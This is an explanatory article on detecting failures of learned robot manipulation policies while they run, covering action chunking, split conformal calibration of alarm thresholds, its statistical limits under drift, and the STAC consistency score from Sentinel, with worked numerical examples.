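# Detecting and recovering from failures of learned robot policies while they run

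## How learned robot policies act, and how they drift

Runtime failure detection means noticing that a robot's attempt at a task is going wrong while the attempt is still under way. It matters especially for robots that run on a learned policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps camera images and the robot's own state (joint angles, gripper opening) to actions. Engineers train the policy on examples instead of writing rules for the task. The policy tends to work in situations that resemble those examples. In other situations it still outputs actions, and the robot may keep moving just as smoothly. A runtime monitor is a program that scores an attempt as it happens and raises an alarm when the score is too high. The robot can then stop and wait for a person, or move back to an earlier point and try again.

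### From demonstrations to action chunks

In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) used 50 demonstrations to train a two-armed robot on a task called Cup and Box. The robot puts a cup into a tray, then grips the tray and moves both to the side of the table. In a demonstration, a person typically steers the arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the commanded joint positions dozens of times a second.

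Behaviour cloning turns these recordings into a policy by ordinary supervised learning. The training program feeds the network a recorded observation, compares the network's output with what the demonstrator did next, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This procedure measures only how closely the network's output matches the demonstrator's actions, with no reference to cups, trays or whether the task was completed.

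The simplest cloned policy predicts one action at a time. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which trains a policy to predict a sequence of future actions, called a chunk, all at once. It uses a transformer, the network design also used in language models. On two simulated tasks, average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions. It dipped slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, where the robot carried out a long plan with almost no fresh visual feedback.

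Robots usually avoid that by replanning before a chunk runs out. In the scheme described in Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a chunk holds h actions. The robot executes the first k of them, and the policy then predicts a new chunk from new images. The old and new chunks overlap on h − k time steps. If h is 16 and k is 8, the policy has made two predictions for each of eight future time steps, one from older images and one from newer ones. A consistency signal is a score for how far the new plan departs from the old one over that overlap.

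ACT can replan at every step, so with chunks of 100 actions, it may have up to 100 predictions for the same moment. Temporal ensembling combines them into one command using a weighted average. The weights are w_i = exp(−m·i), where i = 0 is the oldest prediction and m is a constant the engineer chooses. The oldest prediction therefore counts most, and a smaller m makes the weights more even, so new observations take effect sooner.

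Suppose that three chunks give the gripper's position at one moment as 20 mm, 20 mm and, in the newest, 26 mm. With m = 0.5, the weights from oldest to newest are 1, 0.61 and 0.37, so the robot moves to about 21.1 mm, only slightly over 1 mm from the older plans, although the newest plan differs from them by 6 mm. Averaging makes motion smoother and added 3.3 percentage points to ACT's success rate, but a person watching the arm sees much less of the disagreement than a program reading the chunks can detect.

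### One plan or many

A trained ACT policy outputs one chunk of actions per observation. During training, the network has an extra input, the "style variable", which captures the different ways people perform the same motion. Zhao and colleagues fix that input at zero when the robot is running, so the same images and joint positions always yield the same chunk. A monitor that compares many possible chunks for one observation therefore can't be used with this policy.

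The policy in *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a chunk of random numbers. A network uses the current images to estimate how much of the chunk is noise, and the program subtracts that estimate and repeats until the chunk is usable. Ten rounds took about a tenth of a second on a real robot. Different random starts can produce different chunks, which is useful when a task has more than one good solution. For example, a robot pushing a T-shaped block can go around it on the left or the right. The policy learns both routes, whereas an average of the two might head into the block. Flow matching, a related method, also starts from noise, but its network learns which direction to move in at each point, and the program follows those directions to a finished chunk. Zheng and colleagues tested their monitor on ACT and on a version of ACT with a flow-matching output.

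These designs date from 2023 and remain in use. In *ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers)*, Hugging Face recommends ACT as the first model for newcomers to LeRobot, its robot-learning library, and Agia's dissertation of March 2026 evaluates its monitor on diffusion policies. Much of the commercial effort has gone into larger models called vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes text as well as images and robot state, so one model can follow many instructions, and researchers usually build it on a model already trained on images and text. According to the newsletter Construction Physics, Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia all use VLAs, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released with open weights in 2025, has become widely used. Agia describes even these larger models as highly sensitive to lighting, to the shape and position of objects and to the phrasing of the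 instruction, and says they are well short of human reliability.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that in Cup and Box the gripper closes a few millimetres off centre and tilts the cup. The demonstrators rarely tilted the cup, so the next images differ slightly from the training data, and the policy's predictions are likely to be slightly worse. The worse action tilts the cup further. Researchers call this compounding error, and it carries the robot into out-of-distribution states, which are unlike those the policy was trained on.

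Zhao and colleagues tested a physical robot that had to lift a cable tie with one hand, catch its tail in mid-air with the other and thread it through a loop 3 mm wide. An error of a few millimetres in the first grasp could grow to more than 10 mm by the threading stage. The robot completed the first stage in 92% of attempts, the second in 40% and the third in 20%, though they also blame poor contrast between the black tie and its background.

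Action chunks help by giving the policy fewer chances to make an error. A demonstration in that study lasted 400 to 700 time steps, which chunks of 100 actions would cover in four to seven predictions. But chunking does not teach the policy how to recover after it strays. An older remedy is to run the policy, have an expert supply the correct action wherever it strays, and retrain it. Zhao and colleagues consider this slow and unnatural when the expert has to work through remote-controlled arms.

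A drifting robot sometimes stops or flails, but it often keeps moving fluently, because the network returns a chunk of actions for any image and has learned only from competent, fluent motion. If the cup slips from the gripper on the way to the tray, the arm may still travel to the tray, open its fingers and go on to the next step. Zheng and colleagues describe policies that keep producing "locally self-consistent actions" with no progress on the task. Their ACT policy completed the Cup and Box task in 80% of 20 undisturbed rollouts (a rollout is one complete attempt), but in 15% of rollouts where an operator interfered until some step had visibly failed. The test was deliberately harsh, but it suggests that the policy seldom recovers unaided once a step has gone wrong.

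### Unusual observations, inconsistent plans and failed tasks

An operator cares about whether the task fails. A monitor has to infer this from signals it can compute during the rollout, often how unusual the observation is or how inconsistent the plan is. Both tend to accompany failure, so they are easy to mistake for failure itself.

A robot can succeed at a task even when its observations differ from its training data. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to clean up a spill with white and gray towels, then tested it with a green one. It usually failed but sometimes succeeded. The plan can stay steady too. Suppose there is a new poster on the wall behind the table in Cup and Box. Every frame now differs from the training data, but if the policy's output does not depend on that part of the image, successive chunks agree and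 the cup arrives as usual.

Plans can also change abruptly in a successful run. Zheng and colleagues found harmless jumps in their consistency signal at the transitions between subtasks, probably because successive chunks can belong to different subtasks. For example, one chunk might have the arm lowering the cup and the next have it reaching for the tray. If a policy samples its chunks, two successive plans might also take opposite routes around an obstacle, even though both routes are good.

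A robot can also fail in a familiar scene while its plan stays steady. People pause during demonstrations, and Chi and colleagues report that some policies that predict single actions learn the pause and get stuck in it. The camera image matches the training data, and the policy keeps predicting that the robot should stay put. Agia separates such stalls from erratic failures, in which conflicting plans may, for instance, drive the arm into its surroundings. Comparing plans can catch erratic failures but not stalls, so Agia assigns stalls to a different detector, which assesses progress from video.

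### Building a monitor without failure data

The obvious failure detector, a classifier trained on many failures, is hard to build because it is hard to collect enough failures. Demonstrations don't supply them, since people normally keep only the successful ones. Producing failures on purpose takes robot time. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that had to gather about 2,000 trajectories, which took about two hours even with a robot that reset the scene by itself. It is also unclear when the collection would be complete. In the simple task of putting a square on a peg, one of their policies dropped the square early in some rollouts and late in others, set it down tilted in several ways, or never picked it up. A classifier trained on only some of these failures may miss the rest.

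The alternative is to learn what success looks like and treat large departures from it as suspect. Researchers design or train a score for these departures without using failed examples. They then run the finished policy, set aside some successful rollouts for calibration, and compute the alarm threshold from those rollouts' scores, commonly by split conformal prediction. Zheng and colleagues used ten successful rollouts per task.

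"Without failure data" refers only to building and calibrating the monitor. Testing it still requires failures, because successful rollouts can show how often it raises false alarms but not whether it catches failures. Researchers can also easily use failure data by accident, for example by choosing the setting that gives the best results on the test rollouts.

### How to score a monitor

Suppose that a monitor watches nine rollouts of Cup and Box. All the entries below are invented.

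| Rollout | What happened | First alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | None | Correctly silent |
| 2 | Success | None | Correctly silent |
| 3 | Success | 7 s | False alarm |
| 4 | Success | None | Correctly silent |
| 5 | Success | None | Correctly silent |
| 6 | Cup slips at 4 s | 5 s | Detected |
| 7 | Gripper misses tray at 11 s | 12 s | Detected |
| 8 | Cup tips over at 6 s | 19 s | Detected |
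| 9 | Arm stalls at 8 s | None | Missed |

The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts on which the monitor raises an alarm. Here it is three of four, or 75%. Papers usually call it the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts on which the monitor raises an alarm. Here it is one of five, or 20%. Many papers report its complement, the true negative rate, which here is 80%.

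Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. With rates of 0.75 and 0.80, it is (0.75 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.775. It corrects for the way plain accuracy overrates a monitor when failures are rare. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance. Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a monitor makes. It gives the rates of missed failures and false alarms equal weight, though few operators would consider a missed collision and a needless stop equally bad.

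Detection time is the time from the start of the rollout to the first alarm. It averages 12 seconds over the three detected failures. Because it is not measured from the error, a low average may only mean that the failures came early. Under the usual definition, which Agia states, an alarm at any point in a failed rollout counts as a detection, so rollout 8 counts as detected even though the cup had been lying on its side for 13 seconds when the alarm came. Xu and colleagues therefore compare detection time with the average length of a successful run. An alarm later than that is of little practical use, since a simple timer could have raised it.

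Small samples also make detection rates imprecise. With four failures, catching one more or one fewer changes the rate by 25 percentage points. Xu and colleagues used 2,000 rollouts in simulation but 50 on their real robots, where a person has to set up and watch each attempt.

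## Setting an alarm threshold from successful runs

A monitor's scores have no natural scale. A consistency signal may stay near 3 on one task and near 300 on another, so an engineer can't tell from the number alone whether the policy is failing. Split conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from the scores of successful rollouts and keeps the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen level α on average. "Split" means that these rollouts are separate from the data used to train the policy and the score. The method works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that future successful rollouts resemble those used to set the threshold, and this assumption can easily fail on a working robot.

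### One number per rollout

A rollout may produce hundreds of scores, and a single score above the threshold raises an alarm. If the threshold is set so that 5% of individual scores from successful rollouts exceed it, far more than 5% of successful rollouts will trigger a false alarm. With 100 independent scores per rollout, 99% of them would. Scores from neighbouring time steps are usually similar, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

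The usual solution is to keep only the highest score from each rollout. The monitor raises no alarm during a rollout exactly when that maximum is at or below the threshold, so setting the threshold from these maxima controls the false-alarm rate. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. Conformal prediction treats its data points as interchangeable, which may be true of complete rollouts but not of consecutive moments within one, since each moment depends on the one before.

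This approach gives one threshold for the whole rollout, but FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues' monitor, uses a threshold that changes over time. Lee and Har (2026) preferred a constant threshold in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* because an unfamiliar scene can make the robot faster or slower, so that a given time step no longer falls in the same stage of the task as in the successful runs.

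### Ranking the calibration rollouts

Suppose that the Cup and Box policy has completed nine successful calibration rollouts. Their maxima, invented for this example and sorted from low to high, are 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2 and 5.8. The engineer will accept false alarms in 20% of successful rollouts, so α = 0.2. With n calibration rollouts, the threshold is the k-th smallest maximum, where

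k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is 4.2.

Now the robot completes a tenth successful rollout. If conditions have not changed, nothing distinguishes this rollout from the other nine except that it came last, so its maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds 4.2 only if it is one of the two highest, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

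The general case works the same way. The new maximum exceeds the k-th smallest calibration maximum only if its rank among all n + 1 rollouts is k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so

P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) = 1 − k / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The last step holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties between scores can only lower the probability, since the monitor raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold.

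The derivation assumes that the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent attempts under constant conditions satisfy this assumption. The scores do not have to follow a normal distribution, and the derivation holds even if the score is a poor indicator of failure.

The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new rollout in the ranking, which matters when n is small. With 20 calibration rollouts and α = 0.05, the 95th percentile of the 20 maxima would be the 19th smallest, and a new successful rollout would exceed it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal formula gives k = ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, so the threshold is the largest maximum, and the probability of exceeding it falls to 1/21, or 4.8%.

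### How many rollouts are enough

If there are too few calibration rollouts, k comes out as n + 1, and there is no such maximum to use. The only threshold that would keep the guarantee is then infinitely high, which means a monitor that never raises an alarm. To avoid this, (n + 1)(1 − α) must be no larger than n, and rearranging gives

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

Setting a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate takes at least 9 successful rollouts, a 5% rate takes 19, and a 1% rate takes 99. Zheng and colleagues collected ten rollouts for each task, which can support a rate no lower than 1/11, or about 9%.

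These counts include only successes, so a weak policy needs more attempts to reach them. One that succeeds half the time needs about 38 attempts to yield 19 successes. With the minimum number of successes, the threshold is the highest score in any calibration rollout, so a single odd rollout can determine it. If one of the 19 successes included a near miss with a very high score, the monitor would not raise an alarm for any score up to that one.

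### Nineteen rollouts on a surgical robot

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used exactly this minimum number of successful rollouts. They trained ACT policies for two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two tasks (pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt) on a physical da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. For each task they collected 19 successful rollouts and set α = 0.05. The formula gives k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so each threshold was the largest of 19 maxima.

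Their score comes from a world model, a network that learns how the camera view should change as the robot acts. The monitor first compresses each camera frame into a small grid of numbers. During training on successful demonstrations, the network receives four consecutive frames and the next four commanded actions, and learns to turn random noise into the frame that follows those actions. At run time the monitor reverses this process, working back from the recorded frame to the noise that would have produced it. If the frame doesn't fit the recent images and actions, the noise values are unusually large. The score is the sum of their squares.

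The robot had a wrist camera and a fixed camera, each with its own score and threshold. Huang and colleagues tested them on 80 new successful rollouts and 320 failures. The policy caused 90 of the failures itself, and the researchers induced the other 230, for example by opening the gripper or shifting the tissue.

| | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 80 successes | 2 (2.5%) | 0 (0%) |
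| Detections in 320 failures | 306 (95.6%) | 148 (46.2%) |
| Detection rate, policy's own failures | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| Detection rate, induced failures | 98.7% | 56.5% |

The wrist camera's overall result is strong, particularly because an alarm counted as a detection only if it came at or after the time annotators judged that the failure had begun. The average delay was 0.98 seconds. But most of the failures were induced, and the monitor caught those more often than the policy's own failures, so the 87.8% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

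Both false alarms occurred in the ring task, where they amount to 2 of 20 successful rollouts, or 10%. This is consistent with the rank argument, even though it is above the 5% target. Two or more false alarms occur only if the two highest maxima among all 39 rollouts (19 calibration and 20 test) both belong to test rollouts. The probability of that is 20/39 × 19/38, or about 26%, so one such result in four tasks is unsurprising. When Huang and colleagues trained the world model with four different random seeds, the wrist camera's false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% and its detection rate averaged 93.4%, so the main results are slightly better than typical.

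If an alarm from either camera stops the robot, the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 5% to 10%, because each camera's threshold can contribute up to 5%. In the test, this combination raised false alarms in the same 2.5% of successes as the wrist camera alone and detected 96.2% of failures.

The study also included an uncalibrated monitor that showed video frames to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, and asked whether the robot had failed, yes or no. With wrist-camera video, this monitor raised false alarms in 13 of the 20 successful ring rollouts. Because its output is only yes or no, engineers can't reduce false alarms by raising a threshold.

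### An average over calibration sets

The 5% limit is an average over the random draw of both the new rollout and the 19 calibration rollouts. An engineer normally has only one calibration set and may keep the resulting threshold for months. The guarantee does not rule out that this particular threshold is too low.

Suppose the rollouts are independent and the scores continuous. The true false-alarm rate then exceeds 10% only if the threshold is below the 90th percentile of the maximum scores of all possible successful rollouts. Since the threshold is the largest of 19 maxima, all 19 must be below that percentile. Each has a 0.9 probability of being below it, so the chance is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%. The same calculation with 0.95 gives a 38% chance that the true rate exceeds the 5% target.

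The average is still 5%, because most calibration sets give a lower rate and a few give a much higher one. At the average rate, a robot that completes 200 successful rollouts a day would raise 10 needless alarms a day, but roughly one calibration set in seven would lead to more than 20. If an engineer calibrates four tasks separately, as Huang and colleagues did, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the four true rates is above 10%.

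Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, pointed out this problem early on. They used conformal prediction on a simple artificial problem to build failure predictors from many different training sets, with a target of 5%. The predictors met the target on average across the training sets, but many individual predictors missed it.

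As an alternative they used a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, and the engineer chooses δ. The bound is

true error ≤ training error + √[(D + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N],

where N is the number of training environments and D measures how far training has moved the predictor from its starting version. The added term shrinks only with the square root of N. Even if D is zero and δ is 0.05, it adds about 2 percentage points with 10,000 environments and 37 points with 19.

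Simulation let Farid and colleagues use 20,000 environments to train a crash predictor for a small drone and compute a bound on its error rate. The bound guaranteed a rate of at most 12.8%. The measured rate was 10.1% in simulation, and the predictor made one error in 15 real flights. The training data also included many crashes, because the drone's policy failed in about a quarter of the environments. Few owners of a physical robot arm could collect that many runs or failures.

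For a monitor with a single score and a single threshold, a simpler option is to collect more successful runs and keep setting the threshold at the highest score in any of them. With n runs, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is (1 − α)^n, so the engineer can increase n until that chance falls below 5%.

| False-alarm limit | Successes needed to meet it on average | Successes needed for 95% confidence in one threshold |
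|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

The stronger assurance takes about three times as many rollouts. The largest of 59 maxima is also usually higher than the largest of 19, which raises the threshold and makes the monitor likely to miss more failures.

### No guarantee of catching failures

The rank argument compares a successful rollout only with other successful rollouts, so it doesn't guarantee that any minimum share of failed rollouts will exceed the threshold. A monitor that assigned each rollout a random number would meet the 5% false-alarm limit but detect only about 5% of failures.

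Huang and colleagues came close to this with one of the alternative scores they tried. It used the same world model but measured how much 16 predictions of the upcoming frame differed from one another, without comparing them with the actual frame. After the same calibration on the same 19 rollouts, the wrist-camera version raised no false alarms in 80 successes but detected only 13 of the 320 failures.

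Bounding the number of missed failures requires data on failures. An engineer could rank the scores of failed rollouts in the same way, but the resulting bound would hold only for failures like the ones collected. Farid and colleagues were also able to derive PAC-Bayes bounds on missed failures because they had thousands of simulated crashes.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, many alarms can be false when failures are rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 rollouts, and a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate and detects 95% of failures. The monitor raises about 48 false alarms and 48 correct ones, so an operator who responds to an alarm finds nothing wrong half the time. As the policy improves, a larger share of alarms are false, because there are fewer failures to detect and more successes that can set off a false alarm.

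### When conditions change

Demonstrations already exist and all succeed, but calibrating on them can break exchangeability because a person steering the arms moves differently from the policy. Huang and colleagues compared the maximum scores from successful policy rollouts with those from demonstrations held out of training. The policy's median was 2.2% to 8.4% lower, depending on the task and camera, and its scores were less spread out. A threshold based on demonstrations would probably have been too high, leading to fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

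Changes are harder to control after deployment. Ward and colleagues write that changes in the surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift can shift the scores and void the guarantee. Suppose someone replaces the lamp above the Cup and Box table. The policy may still succeed as often as before, but if the score depends on image features, every successful rollout may have a higher maximum score. A new rollout is then no longer equally likely to take each rank, and the false-alarm rate could be anything.

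Lee and Har tested how well thresholds carry over to altered scenes. They ran π0.5 in LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that moves objects, changes the surroundings or alters an object's appearance. For each group of ten tasks, they calibrated a threshold on 50 successful rollouts in the original scenes and applied the same threshold to the altered ones. They state that the conformal guarantee does not extend to the altered scenes.

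A threshold can fail even when the score separates failures from successes well. One comparison method scores a rollout by how far the policy's internal features are from clusters of features seen in successful rollouts. In one group of tasks with changed surroundings, a failed rollout scored higher than a successful one in about 95% of possible pairs. Yet balanced accuracy at the transferred threshold was only 0.68, and either the detection rate or the true negative rate was below 40%, so the monitor either missed most failures or raised false alarms on most successes. A better-placed threshold would have avoided much of this.

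Lee and Har also tested a physical robot that put a cup in a box. They set the threshold from 20 successful runs with a green cup, then tested with a black one. Their own score, which measures how much the planned actions change when the network's weights are changed slightly at random, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.825 on 30 successful and 20 failed runs. They do not report the false-alarm rate separately. A balanced accuracy of 0.825 could mean 0, 3, 6 or 9 false alarms in the 30 successful runs, so it is unclear whether the false-alarm rate stayed within the 5% limit with the black cup.

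### When the monitor changes the rollout

A monitor can itself break exchangeability if its output affects what the robot does. Calibration rollouts normally come from the policy running alone, and later rollouts come from the same process if the monitor only observes. Stopping the robot at the first alarm doesn't break exchangeability either, because until then the robot behaves exactly as it would without a monitor. In that case, the limit applies to rollouts that would have succeeded without the monitor.

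The threshold's guarantee does not cover alarms raised after the robot resumes from an intervention. If the robot backs up and tries again, it may pass through positions that never occurred in the calibration rollouts, and it has more time to trigger another alarm. A system that makes the robot replan more often whenever the score rises has this problem even with the first alarm, because the replanning has already changed the robot's motion.

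An experiment by Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, suggests how much such changes can matter, although they did not set out to study calibration. They gave OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, four wordings of the same instruction at every step, and the robot executed whichever of the four resulting actions was closest to the others. A monitor might use the disagreement among those actions as a score. From the same starting positions, the success rate fell from 85.6% to 68.8%, and 28% of the attempts ended differently. Repeating the unmodified setup changed the success rate by only 2 points.

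A threshold calibrated on the unmodified policy would not be valid for the modified one, since the two produce different rollouts. An unchanged success rate would not show that the old threshold still applies. Li and colleagues also tried versions that adapted how long the robot acted before replanning, and found no effect on success in the standard benchmark. The successful rollouts could still have had different maximum scores.

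The direct remedy is to collect the calibration rollouts with the full system running, including the monitor's interventions. This becomes circular if those interventions depend on the threshold the engineer is trying to set. One solution is to choose a provisional threshold, hold the interventions that depend on it fixed, and then use fresh rollouts of that system to calibrate a separate threshold for the final alarm.

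### Thresholds that adapt

Ward and colleagues suggest adaptive calibration or periodic refitting for robots that run for a long time. An adaptive threshold moves after every score. In the version that Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses, the update is

q_new = q + η(e − α),

where q is the threshold, e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.095 and a silent step lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one step in 20 produces an alarm. As long as the threshold stays within some finite range, the long-run alarm rate settles at 5%, even if the scores drift and exchangeability fails.

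The update doesn't take into account whether an alarm was correct, so it controls the rate of all alarms, both true and false. Suppose the monitor updates its threshold once per rollout, using the rollout's maximum score, and the policy begins to fail in 20% of rollouts. The threshold will rise until only 5% of rollouts trigger an alarm, so in the long run the monitor can catch at most a quarter of the failures.

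Atarmla calculates how many extra alarms a fault can cause before the threshold adjusts to it. If a camera mount slips and raises every score by 2 from then on, it causes 2/η, or 20, extra alarms. After that, the threshold is 2 units higher and the alarm rate is back at 5%, although the mount is still loose. A slow fault is even harder to notice. If a gripper pad wears down and raises the scores by 0.001 per rollout, the alarm rate increases by 0.001/η, from 5% to 6%, and stays there however worn the pad gets. After 5,000 rollouts, the scores have risen by 5 units, more than twice the effect of the slipped camera, without any burst of alarms.

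A better update formula can't fully solve this. Suppose a monitor has to tolerate harmless drift in the scores of up to 1 unit per week in either direction, and a fault raises the scores by 2 units per week while a harmless change lowers them by 1. The scores then rise by 1 unit per week, as they could from harmless drift alone. If the monitor rarely raises alarms for harmless drift, it will rarely raise one here. Atarmla proves that this applies to any fault up to twice the tolerated speed, whatever the monitor's decision rule and however long it runs. Faults between one and two times the tolerated speed go undetected only when harmless drift runs in the opposite direction, but slower faults can go undetected even without that drift.

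These results come from mathematical proofs and simulated score streams, and Atarmla did not test them on a robot. They still describe a choice that anyone running a robot for months has to make. A fixed threshold may cause repeated false alarms after a harmless lighting change, but it will also keep raising alarms about the loose camera until somebody checks it.

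## Sentinel: comparing successive batches of planned actions

Split conformal prediction limits false alarms for any score, but how many failures a monitor catches depends on the score. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score for policies that sample their action chunks. It measures the consistency of the policy's own plans, whereas earlier monitors checked whether a robot's sensors agreed with one another or stayed consistent over time. The score is half of Sentinel, a system presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2024 and published in the conference proceedings in 2025. The other half uses a vision-language model (VLM) to judge from video of the rollout whether the robot is making progress.

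### How STAC scores a rollout

The consistency score is called STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. In Close Box, one of the simulated test tasks, two mobile robot arms close a box by folding in its three lids. Every 0.8 seconds, a diffusion policy predicts a chunk of 16 actions, and the robots execute four of them before the next prediction.

Each time, the policy samples a batch of 32 chunks from the current observation. The robots carry out only one of them, and the rest are only for the monitor. The last 12 actions of each chunk in the previous batch cover the same time steps as the first 12 actions of each chunk in the new batch, so the monitor keeps only these. It also drops each gripper's open-or-close command, which leaves 12 velocities at each of 12 time steps, or 144 numbers per chunk. The monitor then measures the distance between the two batches,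 adds it to a running total, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

A chunk of actions suits a particular course of events. If the lid moves as it did in training, the policy should plan roughly the same actions from the new images as it did before, so the two batches look alike. If an arm hits the edge of the box and the lid stays open, the new images should lead the policy to plan different actions. Agia and colleagues therefore expected large distances between batches to accompany failure, but the method does not guarantee this.

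A GPU can sample the batch in parallel, and Agia and colleagues call the overhead negligible.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two batches by comparing similarity within each batch to similarity across them. If both batches come from the same distribution, an old chunk is on average about as similar to a new chunk as to another old one. If the distributions differ, similarity across the batches is lower. With a and a′ standing for chunks from the old batch, and b and b′ for chunks from the new one, the formula is

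D = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b)

where the similarity of two chunks is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β).

Here ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical chunks have a similarity of 1, and very different chunks have a similarity close to 0. (Strictly speaking, D is the square of the MMD.)

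Suppose a robot has to go around a block, and each chunk is a single number, the robot's sideways position, which is −1 to the left of the block and +1 to the right. With β = 1, two chunks on the same side have a similarity of 1, and two on opposite sides have a similarity of exp(−4), or 0.018. If the old batch contains one chunk for each side, the average similarity within it, counting each chunk's similarity to itself, is (1 + 1 + 0.018 + 0.018) / 4 = 0.509.

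If the new batch also contains one chunk for each side, all three averages are 0.509 and D is 0. If both new chunks are at +3, where no old chunk was, the average similarity within the new batch is 1, but the average across the batches is 0.009. D is then 0.509 + 1 − 0.018 = 1.49.

| Old batch | New batch | What changed | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 | −1, +1 | Nothing | 0 |
| −1, +1 | +1, +1 | The policy settles on the right | 0.49 |
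| −1, +1 | +3, +3 | The policy plans something new | 1.49 |
| −1, −1 | +1, +1 | The policy reverses a firm plan | 1.96 |

### Why single chunks can mislead

In the first row of the table, both routes are good and the policy's distribution has not changed. Half the time, a monitor that drew one chunk from each batch would still get one going left and one going right, and record a large disagreement. Comparing whole batches avoids this.

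The second row shows that the tolerance is only partial, because D rises when the robot chooses a side, which it must eventually do and which is harmless. This also happens in successful rollouts, so a threshold calibrated on them allows for it. Real batches need many more than two chunks, or they would look different by chance. Agia and colleagues used 256 chunks in tasks where the policy had several good ways to proceed and 32 elsewhere.

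They also tested a simpler score, the distance from the executed chunk to the nearest chunk in the new batch. In Close Box with box sizes outside the range of the demonstrations, it raised false alarms in 73% of successful rollouts, compared with 7% for STAC. With familiar box sizes, the simpler score's rate was slightly lower, at 3% against 6%, so STAC's advantage in this task appeared only when conditions changed. Replacing MMD with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the difference between two distributions, had little effect. Overall accuracy on Close Box was between 92% and 96% for all three versions tested.

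STAC needs a policy that samples its action chunks, so it can't be used with ACT. The later section on TIDE covers consistency signals that need only one chunk at a time.

STAC's detection rate also depends on the time between predictions. In PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, it detected 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions between predictions, 78% with four and 61% with two. Agia and colleagues attribute the drop to the scene changing so little in two steps that successive batches stay similar even when the rollout is going badly. Making a policy replan more often to improve its reactions could therefore make this monitor less sensitive.

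### One threshold for a running total

Adding up the distances lets STAC detect a policy that jitters slightly throughout a rollout, even if no single distance is unusually large. It also simplifies calibration, because MMD is never negative, so the total never falls and reaches its maximum at the end of the rollout. The rank argument for split conformal prediction therefore applies directly to the final totals of successful rollouts.

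Agia and colleagues used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The conformal formula gives k = ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = 49, so the threshold is the second-highest total. They had only ten rollouts for their one physical-robot task, about half the number a 5% limit requires.

Some successful rollouts, such as those in which the policy completed the task with visible jitter, were removed by hand from Sentinel's simulated calibration sets. Keeping them would have raised the threshold, and the monitor would have classified jitter as normal. The drawback is that the false-alarm limit then applies only to successes that would have passed the same inspection.

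Calibrating on the training demonstrations instead of policy rollouts led to many more false alarms. Huang and colleagues found the opposite tendency with their surgical robot, where demonstrations scored higher than the policy's own successes. The direction of the error seems to depend on which score is used, and this is a good reason to calibrate on the policy's own rollouts.

A constant threshold on a running total tends to produce late alarms, especially for failures near the start of a rollout, because the total has to exceed what a successful rollout accumulates from start to finish. Suppose successful Close Box rollouts add about 0.1 per prediction and the threshold is 3.0. After five predictions the total is 0.5. If the policy then becomes erratic and each new distance is 0.3, the total passes 3.0 only after nine more predictions, or 7.2 seconds. If the same change happened when the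 total had reached 2.5, the alarm would come after two predictions.

In the tests with unfamiliar box sizes, STAC raised its alarms an average of 14.7 seconds into rollouts limited to 24 seconds. Agia and colleagues did not mark when each failure began, so it is unclear how much of the 14.7 seconds was delay in detecting the failure.

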